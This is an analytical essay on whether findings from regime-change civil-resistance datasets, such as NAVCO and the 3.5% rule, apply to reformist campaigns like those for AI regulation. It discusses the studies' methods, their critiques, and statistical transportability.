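# Does evidence from regime-change campaigns apply to policy campaigns such as AI regulation?

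## What the regime-change datasets measure

Civil resistance means fighting a political conflict without weapons, through protests, strikes, boycotts and other organised refusals to cooperate. Political scientists have compared it statistically with armed struggle since 2008, and two of their findings are well known outside the field. Between 1900 and 2006, nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Almost no government has survived a nonviolent campaign whose largest event drew 3.5% of the population. The second finding is called the 3.5% rule.

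Both findings come from *maximalist* campaigns, which aim to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. The word "maximalist" refers only to the goal, so even a patient, polite movement for independence is maximalist. Activists in democracies mostly run *reformist* campaigns, or policy campaigns, which aim to change a law, a policy or a practice and leave the government in place. A campaign can be reformist even if it wants parliament to abolish a whole industry. Climate activists have nevertheless planned reformist campaigns around the maximalist figures, and some AI activists now use the same vocabulary.

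The best-documented case is Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that launched in late 2018 and spread to more than 60 countries within about a year. Its American branch wrote on its website that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5% of the population keeps up active resistance. A video from the New York group included the text "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Speaker's notes for the movement's recruiting talk in New Zealand gave a lower threshold of 1 to 3%, a range in which many campaigns in the original data had failed. Roger Hallam, a co-founder, called it scientifically illiterate to say the method would not work, but added that this was basically the first time anyone had tried it in a Western democracy.

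In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Kyle Matthews (2020) collected these statements and objected that the data behind the rule contained no campaign like Extinction Rebellion. Matthews belonged to the movement's group in Dunedin, New Zealand, and wrote as a supporter who wanted its strategy to work. Judging the objection requires looking at how the researchers put the dataset together.

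### How Chenoweth and Stephan built NAVCO

The dataset grew out of an argument at a 2006 workshop on nonviolent resistance, which Erica Chenoweth described in a 2013 talk (Chenoweth 2013). Chenoweth, then a doctoral student of political violence, told the organisers that unarmed methods might work for labour rights or environmental reform but generally could not overthrow a dictator. Maria Stephan, the future co-author, challenged Chenoweth to prove it. The question from the start was therefore whether unarmed struggle could match armed struggle in achieving the goals people usually take up arms for. Nobody at the workshop doubted that unarmed methods could work for environmental reform, and the project did not study it.

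Stephan and Chenoweth published their first results in an article, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), and the full account in a book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011). Both use the first version of NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), a list of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, more than a hundred of them nonviolent. A campaign in NAVCO is a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. It has recognisable leaders and often a name, which excludes riots and spontaneous crowds.

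To be included, a campaign also needed one of three goals: changing the regime, ending a foreign occupation, or winning secession or self-determination. The dataset still includes about ten campaigns, out of 323, that fitted none of these, such as the struggle against apartheid in South Africa. In the book's opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan explain that they chose these goals because they are a hard test for civil resistance. Scholars associated such goals with violence, and civil rights and human rights with nonviolent methods.

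Regime change is a hard case for nonviolence only in the sense that violence was expected to have the advantage. If nonviolence works better than violence there, that is some reason to expect it to work better elsewhere too, although activists who want a policy such as a carbon tax are rarely choosing between protest and armed revolt. It is no reason to expect policy campaigns to have the same success rate or the same threshold of participation.

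Classifying the campaigns took judgement, since many involved both violent and nonviolent methods. The African National Congress used both over its history, and armed and unarmed groups often pursue the same goal at the same time. Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign by its main method, so one that committed a significant amount of violence counted as violent even if it also used nonviolent methods. Government violence against a campaign did not affect its label. Chenoweth and Stephan excluded military coups because they wanted to study challengers from outside the state.

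To list nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan searched the literature on social movements, checked the results against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked specialists what was missing. For violent campaigns they relied mainly on the Correlates of War project, a database that includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. Both methods miss small failures. A protest that the police broke up on its first afternoon seldom appears in the literature, and a guerrilla band that the army destroyed in a week does not reach a thousand dead. In their article, Chenoweth and Stephan call this the study's major limitation and worry about it especially for the nonviolent campaigns. In their book, they reply that it affects both kinds. If it affects them equally, as it may, the comparison between them holds. But the success rate by itself describes only campaigns that had already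 grown large enough for someone to record, so a group of twenty founders can learn very little from it about their own chances.

Descriptions of NAVCO disagree about whether the time limit for success is one year or two, because the article and the book use different rules. In the article, a campaign succeeded if it reached its stated objective within two years of its *end*. In the book, it had to achieve its goal in full within one year of the *peak* of activity. A movement that drew its largest crowds in 1985, dissolved in 1990 and saw the regime fall in 1991 therefore succeeded under the first rule but failed, or at best partly succeeded, under the second. Matthews cites both publications but gives only the two-year rule.

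Under both rules, the campaign must also have had a discernible effect on the outcome. The Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation does not count as a full success, because the Germans left Greece as a result of the Allied victory. Campaigns that won significant concessions, such as local power-sharing, without reaching their goal count as a "limited success". Campaigns still under way in 2006 count as failures.

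On this coding, Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. This is the source of the claim that nonviolent campaigns are "twice as likely" to succeed. Political scientists still disagree about how solid the comparison is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) judged that the data do not support a strong nonviolent advantage. Stephan and Chenoweth issued corrected tables in April 2026 and defended the finding that August in a working paper listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

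The average also hides variation by goal, which matters to anyone applying it to a new kind of campaign. The nonviolent advantage was large for campaigns against a regime and slight for campaigns over territory. For secession it reversed, since no nonviolent campaign had succeeded and only four of the 41 violent ones had. So even among these three maximalist goals, the goal did much to determine whether nonviolence was more successful than violence.

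### Why nonviolent campaigns won more often

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation begins with who can take part. Joining a guerrilla force requires fitness, training, secrecy and a willingness to kill, whereas almost anyone can stay home from work, and children and pensioners can bang pots at an agreed hour. People also find it easier to join when they can see others taking part. In the Boulder talk, Chenoweth imagined being invited by a neighbour to an eight o'clock demonstration under a dictatorship. A cautious person would wait until half past, look out of the window, and go down if there were six thousand people in the square but stay in if there were only six.

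Lower barriers bring larger and more varied crowds. The average nonviolent campaign in the data was four times the size of the average violent one, and its members were often more representative of the country by age, sex, class and party. A large movement survives the arrest of its leaders, has more people thinking up tactics, and can stop more of the country's daily business. When the streets become too dangerous, it can also switch from demonstrations to strikes and stay-at-home days, which soldiers find hard to suppress. In the Philippines in 1986, for example, Cory Aquino led a rally of two million people after Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that monitors said he had lost. A general strike followed, along with a boycott of the state media and a run on the state-controlled banks.

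Variety matters for the next step, *defection*, in which people the target depends on, such as soldiers, officials or employees, withdraw their cooperation. A broad movement includes their relatives and neighbours. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on the crowds that came to Belgrade to remove Slobodan Milošević, and one officer later explained that he had known his children were there. In Manila, part of the army sided with Aquino, and civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to shield them from troops still loyal to Marcos. Marcos left the country within days.

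The evidence for this link is the strongest in the chain, but it is mixed. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when the security forces broke down in large numbers and stopped carrying out orders. Campaigns were more than four times as likely to succeed where this happened. It happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Yet when they tested directly whether nonviolent methods made such defections more likely, they found no significant effect. They suggest that the measure was too narrow because it missed civil servants and other civilians, whose defections mattered more in several of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. They may well be right. The 52% figure also means that close to half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without such defections by security forces, through some other route that the dataset did not record.

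The last cause is backfire, in which a government's violence against unarmed people turns its own supporters, the wider public and foreign states against it. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred peaceful protesters in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor. A British cameraman filmed the killings, and the broadcast caused outrage abroad. The independence movement built its new strategy around nonviolent protest, some of it inside Indonesia. Stephan and Chenoweth found that among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully, and about twelve times as likely to win limited concessions.

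Nonviolent movements withstood repression much better than armed ones did, but the figures do not show that it helped them. When Stephan and Chenoweth analysed nonviolent campaigns separately, a crackdown had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Activists sometimes conclude from the data that repression helps, and Matthews comes close to this view, writing that the research suggests repression may make social change more likely.

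### Where the 3.5% rule came from

Chenoweth worked out the 3.5% rule after the original book, while preparing a workshop for activists, and announced it in the Boulder talk. Researchers used to say that no government could survive if 5% of its people mobilised against it. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, traces that idea to Mark Lichbach's 1995 book *The Rebel's Dilemma*. Chenoweth checked it against NAVCO's participation figures and found that the threshold could be lower. No campaign had failed after reaching 3.5% of the population, every campaign that reached it was nonviolent, and many campaigns had won with far fewer people. In 2013, 3.5% of the US population was almost 11 million people.

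The percentage is based on the highest number of people seen directly confronting the opponent at a peak event, usually a mass demonstration, according to a note to the published text of Chenoweth's talk. It is not a running total, and it does not measure how long anyone stayed. In the talk, however, Chenoweth spoke of "active and sustained participation", and Extinction Rebellion's American branch repeated the word "sustained". The movement used a record of peak crowds to make a forecast about months of disruption.

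Chenoweth offers three reasons why a crowd of that size might bring down a government. It disrupts the economy, which makes it harder for the government to hold on. It reveals, and adds to, a much larger group of sympathisers who are not in the street. It also persuades people inside the elite that the movement has reached critical mass, so they change sides while they still can. Even if all three are right, the percentage could partly be a result of the government's weakness. People join when it looks safe, as in Chenoweth's own story of the neighbour and the window, and it looks safest when the government is already losing control. The countries with the largest crowds may therefore include many where the regime was about to fall.

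Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, told a group in Sheffield in December 2019 that none of the movements that passed 3.5% had been trying to. Read said they were trying to speak to their whole country, and the number was a by-product of doing that well. Chenoweth has likewise warned that the historical campaigns took place before the rule had a name, and that nobody knows whether it will hold once organisers aim for it, especially if they skip the training and local organising that earlier movements needed to draw a crowd that large.

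The 3.5% rule also has an exception. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024, first released in 2020) reports that Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 drew over 6% of the population at its peak and appears to have failed decisively. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency, not a law, and describes the 3.5% as a descriptive statistic about past movements. Reaching the threshold was not necessary for success either, since the same paper reports that most successful mass nonviolent movements never did.

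### What the data leave out

Matthews searched the dataset for campaigns that resembled Extinction Rebellion's. It contained no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, all countries where Extinction Rebellion was active. Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia were included because people there resisted a foreign occupation or Soviet rule. Matthews also found no campaigns for environmental legislation, no strikes over pay or conditions and, apart from the fight against apartheid, no civil rights campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth say in the article that they deliberately omitted major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights movement.

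Matthews draws the line between autocracies and liberal democracies, but the more relevant distinction seems to be what a campaign demands. Some of the targets in NAVCO were democracies, including Britain in the campaign for Indian independence, which Matthews mentions. The article includes a democracy score for each target, and among campaigns that met with repression, those against more democratic opponents were more likely to succeed. NAVCO leaves out campaigns for policy change under any regime, so a movement for cleaner air would be missing whether it took place in a dictatorship or in Denmark. A statistical control for democracy can't make up for the absence of such campaigns.

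Besides the hard-case argument, a PBS commentary (2023) gives a practical reason for leaving out reform campaigns. It is clear whether a dictator has gone, but campaigns over civil rights, women's suffrage and animal cruelty have no such clear end point, so it is harder to say who won. NAVCO's coding would fit them badly. A climate act may pass in a weakened form five years after the largest march, take effect three years later and be repealed by the next government. That campaign would not count as a success under the book's one-year limit, and it is unclear when it should count as one instead. Policy campaigns ordinarily end in partial victory, which is a middle category in NAVCO.

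In 2016, before Extinction Rebellion existed, Chenoweth was asked on a radio programme whether the success rates would be the same for anti-war, anti-nuclear, economic justice or indigenous rights campaigns. "The answer is we don't know yet", Chenoweth said, because researchers had not fully developed the means of collecting such data. Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang have since compiled Major Episodes of Contention (MEC), a dataset that includes reform campaigns. The 2020 paper also cautions that the 3.5% rule may not apply to reform movements whose goals differ from those in NAVCO.

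Matthews argues that Extinction Rebellion settled on mass disruption in capital cities because it believed that science had proved the method, and so dismissed alternatives such as lobbying, local declarations of climate emergency or blockades of fossil fuel companies. Matthews admits to having no proof that those work better, and does not quite say that the movement chose the wrong strategy, nor does this evidence show that it did. Activists have copied a tactic for its visibility before. In the 1980s American students built replica shantytowns on campus to make their colleges sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic was photogenic and spread fast, but a 1999 study by the sociologist Sarah Soule, which Matthews describes, found that colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than colleges without them.

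The 3.5% rule was just as catchy. On 27 September 2019, an estimated 170,000 people, or 3.5% of New Zealand's population, joined a climate strike. News reports cited Chenoweth and Stephan to explain why the number was significant, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch announced that it was enough to change the world.

### The AI campaigns

Campaigns against *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are more recent, and their demands vary. Pause AI wants developers to stop training more powerful systems for now, and marchers at its London demonstration in November 2026 called for a moratorium and international regulation (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at most mental tasks, and on anything beyond it. Stop The AI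 Race, founded by the former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, asked for a treaty between the United States and China to prohibit superintelligence, also in November 2026 (Enikos, *Stop The AI Race*). Trazzi had asked for much less in September 2025, when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get its chief executive to say that the company would release no more frontier models if its rivals stopped too (Thubron 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Other campaigners favour licensing, which would require companies to get official permission to train or release a powerful model, and residents' groups oppose the construction of particular data centres. All these demands would leave the government in office, so the campaigns are reformist, and some of them target a company rather than a state.

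The language of civil resistance is strongest in Stop AI. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, came from climate activism and met Sam Kirchner, another early member, through Pause AI. Both wanted direct action, which Pause AI does not allow, and Stop AI went on to block and chain the doors of OpenAI's offices. Morgan (2026), in a profile for the online magazine UnHerd, traces Reichstadter's conviction to an earlier cause. In June 2022, during a 28-hour protest on top of a bridge in Washington against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, Reichstadter told viewers of an Instagram video that "civil resistance works" and urged them to learn about it. The phrase is nearly the title of Chenoweth and Stephan's book, and he was applying it to a policy dispute in a democracy. Stop AI also argues on its website that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly once "a large enough group of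 people" cooperates. This is a version of the 3.5% rule that gives no number and is not restricted to campaigns against regimes and occupiers.

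## When a finding about one kind of campaign applies to another

People who repeat "civil resistance works" usually have several findings in mind. The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* quotes a sentence from the website of Harvard's Carr Center, a human rights institute, that combines the twofold advantage and the 3.5% rule. American activists adopted the 3.5% rule. After protests on 5 April 2025 that drew perhaps three million people, the 50501 movement told its Instagram followers that at 3.5% "transformative change is inevitable".

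Such statements tend to combine four claims: that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, that they do about twice as well, that 3.5% participation is enough, and that campaigns succeed because of participation and defection. Some of these could be true of policy campaigns and others false, because each depends on a different assumption.

### What each claim assumes

The finding that nonviolence works better than violence only ranks the two methods. It applies to policy campaigns if violence is also the worse method there, which is quite likely, though policy campaigners rarely choose between the two.

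People also misdescribe what the research compared. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids, the sociologist Robb Willer summarised it as showing that campaigns were twice as successful "if they maintained nonviolent discipline than if they did not" (quoted in Revkin 2025, *What Social Scientists Say About Violent and Peaceful Resistance to Tyrannical Takeovers*). But the NAVCO comparison was between mainly nonviolent campaigns and armed ones. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues 2026) points out that NAVCO's violent category rests largely on organised armed conflict and leaves out much incidental violence, such as property damage and clashes with police. A mostly peaceful movement in which a few people burn cars would probably count as nonviolent, so the doubling is little evidence of how much the burning cars hurt its chances of success.

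Applying "twice as well" to another kind of campaign requires assuming that either the ratio or the gap between the success rates stays constant. In the original data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, a ratio of about two and a gap of 27 percentage points. Chenoweth's later figures for 1900 to 2015, published in Diplomatic Courier, are about 50% and 25%. Where violent campaigns succeed 5% of the time, nonviolent ones would succeed 10% of the time if the original ratio holds and 32% if the gap does. The ratio can't hold where violent campaigns succeed 60% of the time, because doubling that gives 120%. The data on maximalist campaigns can't show which of the two stays constant in other kinds of campaign.

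The 3.5% claim does not compare nonviolent campaigns with violent ones. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that this share of the population "guarantees a successful campaign", but Chenoweth's later caution about Bahrain supersedes that wording. For the figure to hold in a policy campaign, the crowds must have caused the earlier victories, and a crowd of the same relative size must put enough pressure on the new target. The second condition is hard to meet because the number needed could vary enormously even if participation helped everywhere. For example, 1% of the population might be ample for a ban on plastic bags, while no march of any size might be enough to close a profitable industry.

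The claim about participation and defection contains no number, but it applies only if the target depends on people who might withdraw their cooperation and a large movement makes them more likely to do so. Chenoweth explained on PolicyCast, a Harvard podcast, that the research covers nonviolent resistance "above and beyond just protest", and that there is no evidence that protests succeed on their own. An organiser who uses the findings to justify a single enormous march is therefore going beyond the evidence, even in a dictatorship.

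### Reweighting by type of case

Statisticians meet the same problem, which they call transportability, when a drug trial enrols patients unlike those a hospital treats. The question is whether, and under what assumptions, an effect estimated in one population can be calculated for another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalized it. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that the older literature mainly lists "threats", or things that might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They wanted "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify applying the result elsewhere if they were true.

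Matthews's objection to Extinction Rebellion, that the dataset held no campaign like it, is a serious threat in this sense. But a difference between two settings matters only if it changes the effect. Serbia and New Zealand have different national sports, for example, but nobody thinks the 3.5% rule depends on that.

The simplest way to carry an effect across is to split the cases into types, estimate the effect within each type, and then average using the proportions found in the new setting. Let D₁ be the nonviolent advantage among campaigns of type 1, in percentage points, and s₁ the share of type 1 in the new setting. Then

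D(new) = s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + s₃D₃ + …

with one term for every type. Suppose nonviolence had an advantage of 35 points in campaigns against a regime. For secession, where only violent campaigns ever succeeded, the figure was about minus 10. In a region where 80% of campaigns are against a regime and 20% are for secession, the predicted advantage is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 10, or 26 points. Reverse the proportions and it is minus 1. The effect within each type has not changed at all, yet the average advantage has vanished.

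This calculation gives the right answer under two conditions. First, the effect within each type must be the same in both settings, so the types have to capture every difference between the settings that alters the effect. Second, every type that occurs in the new setting must also occur in the old data, which statisticians call positivity.

Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the general test behind the formula. An effect is transportable if it can be rewritten so that every quantity that differs between the two populations can be measured by observing the new one. The proportions s₁, s₂ and so on meet this condition because they require only counting. The right formula also depends on why the populations differ. If they differ in age, age can serve as a type, because a treatment doesn't change anyone's age. Crowd size is harder because choosing nonviolence affects it, so the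 proportions have to be worked out separately for nonviolent and violent campaigns.

### When a type has no cases

An example from public health shows what happens when a type is missing. A clinic where 57% of patients are women wants to know whether offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections, instead of walk-in appointments, would get more patients tested. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, take data from a real trial of the two offers and delete all the women, so that they can later check their methods against the full results. Among the 1,016 men who remain, 53% of those offered the kits took a test within six weeks, against 21% of those offered appointments.

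Leaving age aside, the formula gives the overall effect at the clinic as 0.43 × 32 points for the men plus 0.57 times the effect among women, on whom the trial now has no data. A difference between two percentages must lie between minus 100 and plus 100 points, so the overall effect lies between roughly minus 44 and plus 71 points. The data on men rule out effects outside that range.

The NAVCO data don't narrow the range of possible effects for policy campaigns. Suppose the new setting consists only of campaigns for laws restraining one industry under an elected government. That type then has a share of 1 and every other type has a share of zero, so the evidence on regimes, occupations and secession gets zero weight in the sum. NAVCO has no cases of the remaining type, so its effect is unknown and could lie anywhere from minus 100 points (every violent campaign succeeds and every nonviolent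 one fails) to plus 100 (the reverse).

Nobody believes either extreme of the range, but the reasons for rejecting them come from outside the dataset. One person might think that peaceful policy campaigns win 60% of the time and violent ones 10%, another might think the reverse, and both could accept every figure Chenoweth and Stephan published. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity identifiable only if any two models that share the same assumptions and fit the same data must agree on it. These two views fit the same data but disagree about the success rates, so the rates are not identifiable from those data. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends the point to cases where a range of values is missing, such as ages that a trial did not enrol, and where the observed data again cannot rule out rival answers.

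Adding one assumption narrows the range a good deal. Suppose violent campaigns for policy change succeed at most 10% of the time. Nonviolent campaigns could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so their advantage lies between minus 10 and plus 100 percentage points. That rules out a large advantage for violence but doesn't show that nonviolence works better. Suppose instead that the nonviolent advantage in policy campaigns is within 20 points of the 27-point average for maximalist ones. It then lies between 7 and 47 points, which means nonviolent campaigns succeed more often.

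The second assumption would have failed within NAVCO itself, although it looks modest. The nonviolent advantage for secession campaigns is about minus 10 points, which is 37 points below the average. Someone who had studied every other kind of campaign and allowed a 20-point margin for secession would have wrongly expected a nonviolent advantage. Amending a statute differs from toppling a government at least as much as secession does, so margins of this size deserve little trust when they are chosen by intuition.

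Researchers in other fields have calculated how wrong such an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) estimates how family planning affects women's employment in Nigeria and Senegal. Its method allows for an unmeasured characteristic that changes the effect and is more or less common in the target population than among the women studied. The conclusion holds until that imbalance exceeds a factor of about 2 in Nigeria and 1.4 in Senegal. This method can't be used to extend NAVCO's findings to policy campaigns, because NAVCO contains none and no finite factor can describe that imbalance.

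Zivich and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, each with a counterpart in the argument about protest. The first is to answer a narrower question, about male patients only or about campaigns against governments only. This is safe, but it doesn't tell the clinic what to offer women. The second is to leave the patient's sex or the campaign's goal out of the analysis and assume that it makes no difference, as Extinction Rebellion in effect did with campaign goals. The third is to combine the trial data with outside evidence about the missing group, using a realistic range of uncertainty for that evidence. When Zivich and colleagues tested these methods, only the third answered the original question accurately, and only when they chose the outside model carefully. For protest, the obvious outside evidence is a dataset that includes reform campaigns, such as MEC.

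### Support factors

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, asks the same question less formally. A cause seldom produces its effect alone. A struck match, for example, lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen. Cartwright calls such further conditions *support factors*. Evidence that something worked in one place shows that its support factors were present there, but not whether they are present anywhere else.

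One of Cartwright's examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that children learned more in smaller classes, but when California began cutting class sizes across the state in 1996, the results were disappointing. Smaller classes had worked in Tennessee because the schools in the experiment had room for the extra classes and enough qualified teachers. California cut class sizes statewide all at once, ran short of both, and filled many of the new posts with people who had little training.

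Whether a finding about regime change applies to a policy campaign depends on what else had to be true for crowds and defections to bring down a government. When Serbian police ignored the order to fire in 2000, their refusal mattered because Milošević could not stay in office without them. A parliament that declines to pass an AI law needs no soldiers to enforce its decision, because the companies carry on if it does nothing. For defection to work in a campaign for such a law, it has to come from people whose cooperation the target does need, and they will be different people from the police and soldiers who matter in regime change.

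Researchers may also be able to use support factors to compare the two kinds of campaign, even though NAVCO contains no policy campaigns. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that researchers cannot adjust for a characteristic that completely separates the old cases from the new ones. If every trial took place in a teaching hospital and every new patient attends a community clinic, researchers cannot reweight the trial results by type of hospital. The goal of a campaign separates NAVCO's campaigns from policy campaigns in the same way. But type of hospital is probably a proxy for other things, such as nursing levels, and some teaching hospitals have nursing levels similar to those in clinics. The goal of a campaign may likewise be a proxy for how much the target would lose by giving in, or how far it depends on the people protesting. A researcher who measured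 those directly could compare maximalist and policy campaigns that resemble each other. The researcher would need a good theory of which factors matter, and if it left one out, the campaigns would again differ in a way the researcher could not adjust for.

### How solid the original estimate is

Pearl and Bareinboim wrote about applying effects learned from experiments to new settings. NAVCO's data are observational, since nobody randomly assigned movements to violent or nonviolent methods. An estimate from NAVCO may therefore already be wrong for the campaigns it covers, and applying it to a new setting can add further error.

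Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight regressions that form the main statistical case in Chenoweth and Stephan's book. Each regression estimates how much more likely a nonviolent campaign was to succeed than a violent one, holding a different set of characteristics of the campaign and its target constant. Dworschak obtained the same coefficients as the book, apart from rounding, but not the same significance levels. The percentages in the last two columns are significance thresholds. A result that passes the 1% threshold would be very unlikely if there were no effect, and one that passes only the 10% threshold is much weaker evidence.

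| Model | Campaigns | Coefficient for nonviolence | Standard error | Threshold marked in the book | Threshold for nonviolence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 153 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1% | none |
| 3 | 163 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1% | none |
| 4 | 323 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 323 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 323 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 134 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 10% | 10% |
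| 8 | 134 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1% | none |

In models 2, 3 and 8, the book marked a coefficient as highly significant when it was not significant. A footnote explained that nonviolence and the number of participants were jointly significant, which does not mean that either was significant on its own. Model 8 holds the most characteristics constant. Its coefficient of 0.43 corresponds to odds of success about 1.5 times as high for nonviolent campaigns, but with a standard error of 0.68, the data are compatible with anything from less than half the odds to almost six times the odds. The three models that cover all 323 campaigns give much clearer results, but they have fewer controls. The larger sample does not fully explain the clearer results, since the pattern of significance stayed the same when Dworschak ran all eight models on the same campaigns.

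Failed nonviolent campaigns are more likely than failed violent ones to go unrecorded, so Dworschak tested how much the missing failures might matter. In a 2015 review of South American cases that Dworschak cites, Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 campaigns that NAVCO should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the dataset had gaps but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

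To simulate such gaps, Dworschak took 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the regressions had skipped because of missing data, and filled in the blanks with 50 sets of plausible values. Dworschak then drew extra failures from this pool, added them to model 7, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. In most runs, adding just one failed campaign pushed the result past the 10% threshold.

The loss of significance is less serious than it sounds, because Model 7 had only just met the weakest conventional threshold and a small change was enough to push it below. Losing significance also doesn't mean that the estimated advantage disappeared. Chenoweth and Stephan had run a harsher test, which treated half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not have a higher success rate. But that test compared raw success rates and did not adjust for the other differences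 between campaigns that the regressions are meant to control for.

Dworschak acknowledges that controlling for crowd size is also a problem. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, holding their number constant removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. Without that control, the coefficient for nonviolence rose and withstood more added failures, although Dworschak found that an unmeasured factor might still account for it. The weak coefficients therefore count more against the idea that nonviolence has some power apart from numbers than against the claim that participation produces success.

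The unmeasured factor may be the movement's own expectations. In an online discussion of *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, a commenter called gjm suggested that people who expect to win easily may see no need for weapons, while people facing a ruthless and secure regime may conclude that they need them. Nonviolence and success would then be correlated even if the choice of method made no difference. The usual statistical remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects a campaign's success only by affecting whether it is nonviolent, but such variables are hard to find in politics.

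Crabtree and Holbein reject Chenoweth and Stephan's use of instrumental variables because they judge the assumptions implausible and the resulting estimates unstable. They also report that modest, reasonable changes to the models alter the main results, and that the book misreported some results in ways that made the data look more favourable to civil resistance. The significance marks on models 2, 3 and 8 would fit that description. Crabtree and Holbein find "no clear basis" for a substantial nonviolent advantage, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Dworschak similarly suggests that the results at most indicate no difference between violent and nonviolent methods.

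Chenoweth and Stephan's August reply, listed on Erica Chenoweth's website, is titled *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The dispute is still open, but neither outcome would show that the doubled success rate applies to campaigns for AI regulation. If the critics are right, the doubling may not exist, and if Chenoweth and Stephan are right, it holds for maximalist campaigns but the data still include no policy campaigns.

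### Effects that change over time

Even a campaign against a dictator in 2026 takes place later than those in the original data. Dahl and colleagues tested whether the effect of mass mobilisation on democratisation has been stable since 1900. They used a new dataset of opposition movements, keeping only the campaigns that demanded democratic reforms and drew at least a thousand participants in a year. They estimated each undemocratic country's chance of a transition to democracy in each year up to 2019, based on whether such a campaign was under way or had ended within the previous two years. They controlled for income, population and the age of the regime.

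In a model with a single effect for the whole period, mobilisation made a transition more likely, as earlier studies had found. When the effect could vary from year to year, it was clearly positive from the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000, and was no longer statistically significant by about 2014. There was no detectable effect before or after that period. Letting the influence of income or population vary in the same way improved the model far less, so the change seems to lie in mobilisation itself.

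A few famous revolutions don't account for the pattern. When randomly chosen successes from the peak years were relabelled as failures, it took more than 20 to flatten the peak noticeably. The recent decline is somewhat more fragile, since changing about ten failures after 2010 into transitions would have weakened it substantially. Where no effect was detected, there may still be a small one that the limited number of cases can't reveal, particularly in the early decades, when few countries had mass movements.

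Because NAVCO's first version stops in 2006, it covers most of the years in which mobilisation worked best and none of the years after the decline. Dahl and colleagues measure transitions to democracy, while NAVCO measures whether campaigns reached their goals. But in Chenoweth's own figures, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns also fell, from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, puts the rate of defeat since 2010 at about 90% for movements that demand democracy.

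One explanation is that regimes have adapted their repression. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026), an article in the Journal of Democracy, makes this argument and calls the theory of nonviolent struggle "out of date" but not broken. It holds that mass movements still topple dictators but then struggle to secure democracy. Dahl and colleagues, however, found that although rulers who faced mass mobilisation were more likely to lose office for most of the twentieth century, that link too became indistinguishable from zero around 2010. They doubt that any single cause explains the change, and suggest looking at the incentives of ruling elites and at international conditions. Those would be support factors, and if they can disappear within a decade for the same kind of campaign, it is hard to assume they will be present for a different kind.

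### The case for using the findings anyway

Campaigners still have to choose a method, and there is a reasonable case for letting the regime-change research inform that choice. Much of Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation does not depend on the government being a dictatorship. People everywhere are more willing to join something safe and legal than something dangerous. Officials learn from a large crowd about opinions they may have underestimated, and a strike costs money under any system of government. Elected politicians might even be easier to move, since they face voters again in a few years and usually can't use lethal force against them. If these mechanisms are general, the lack of evidence on policy campaigns as a whole matters less, because the evidence for each mechanism can come from elsewhere.

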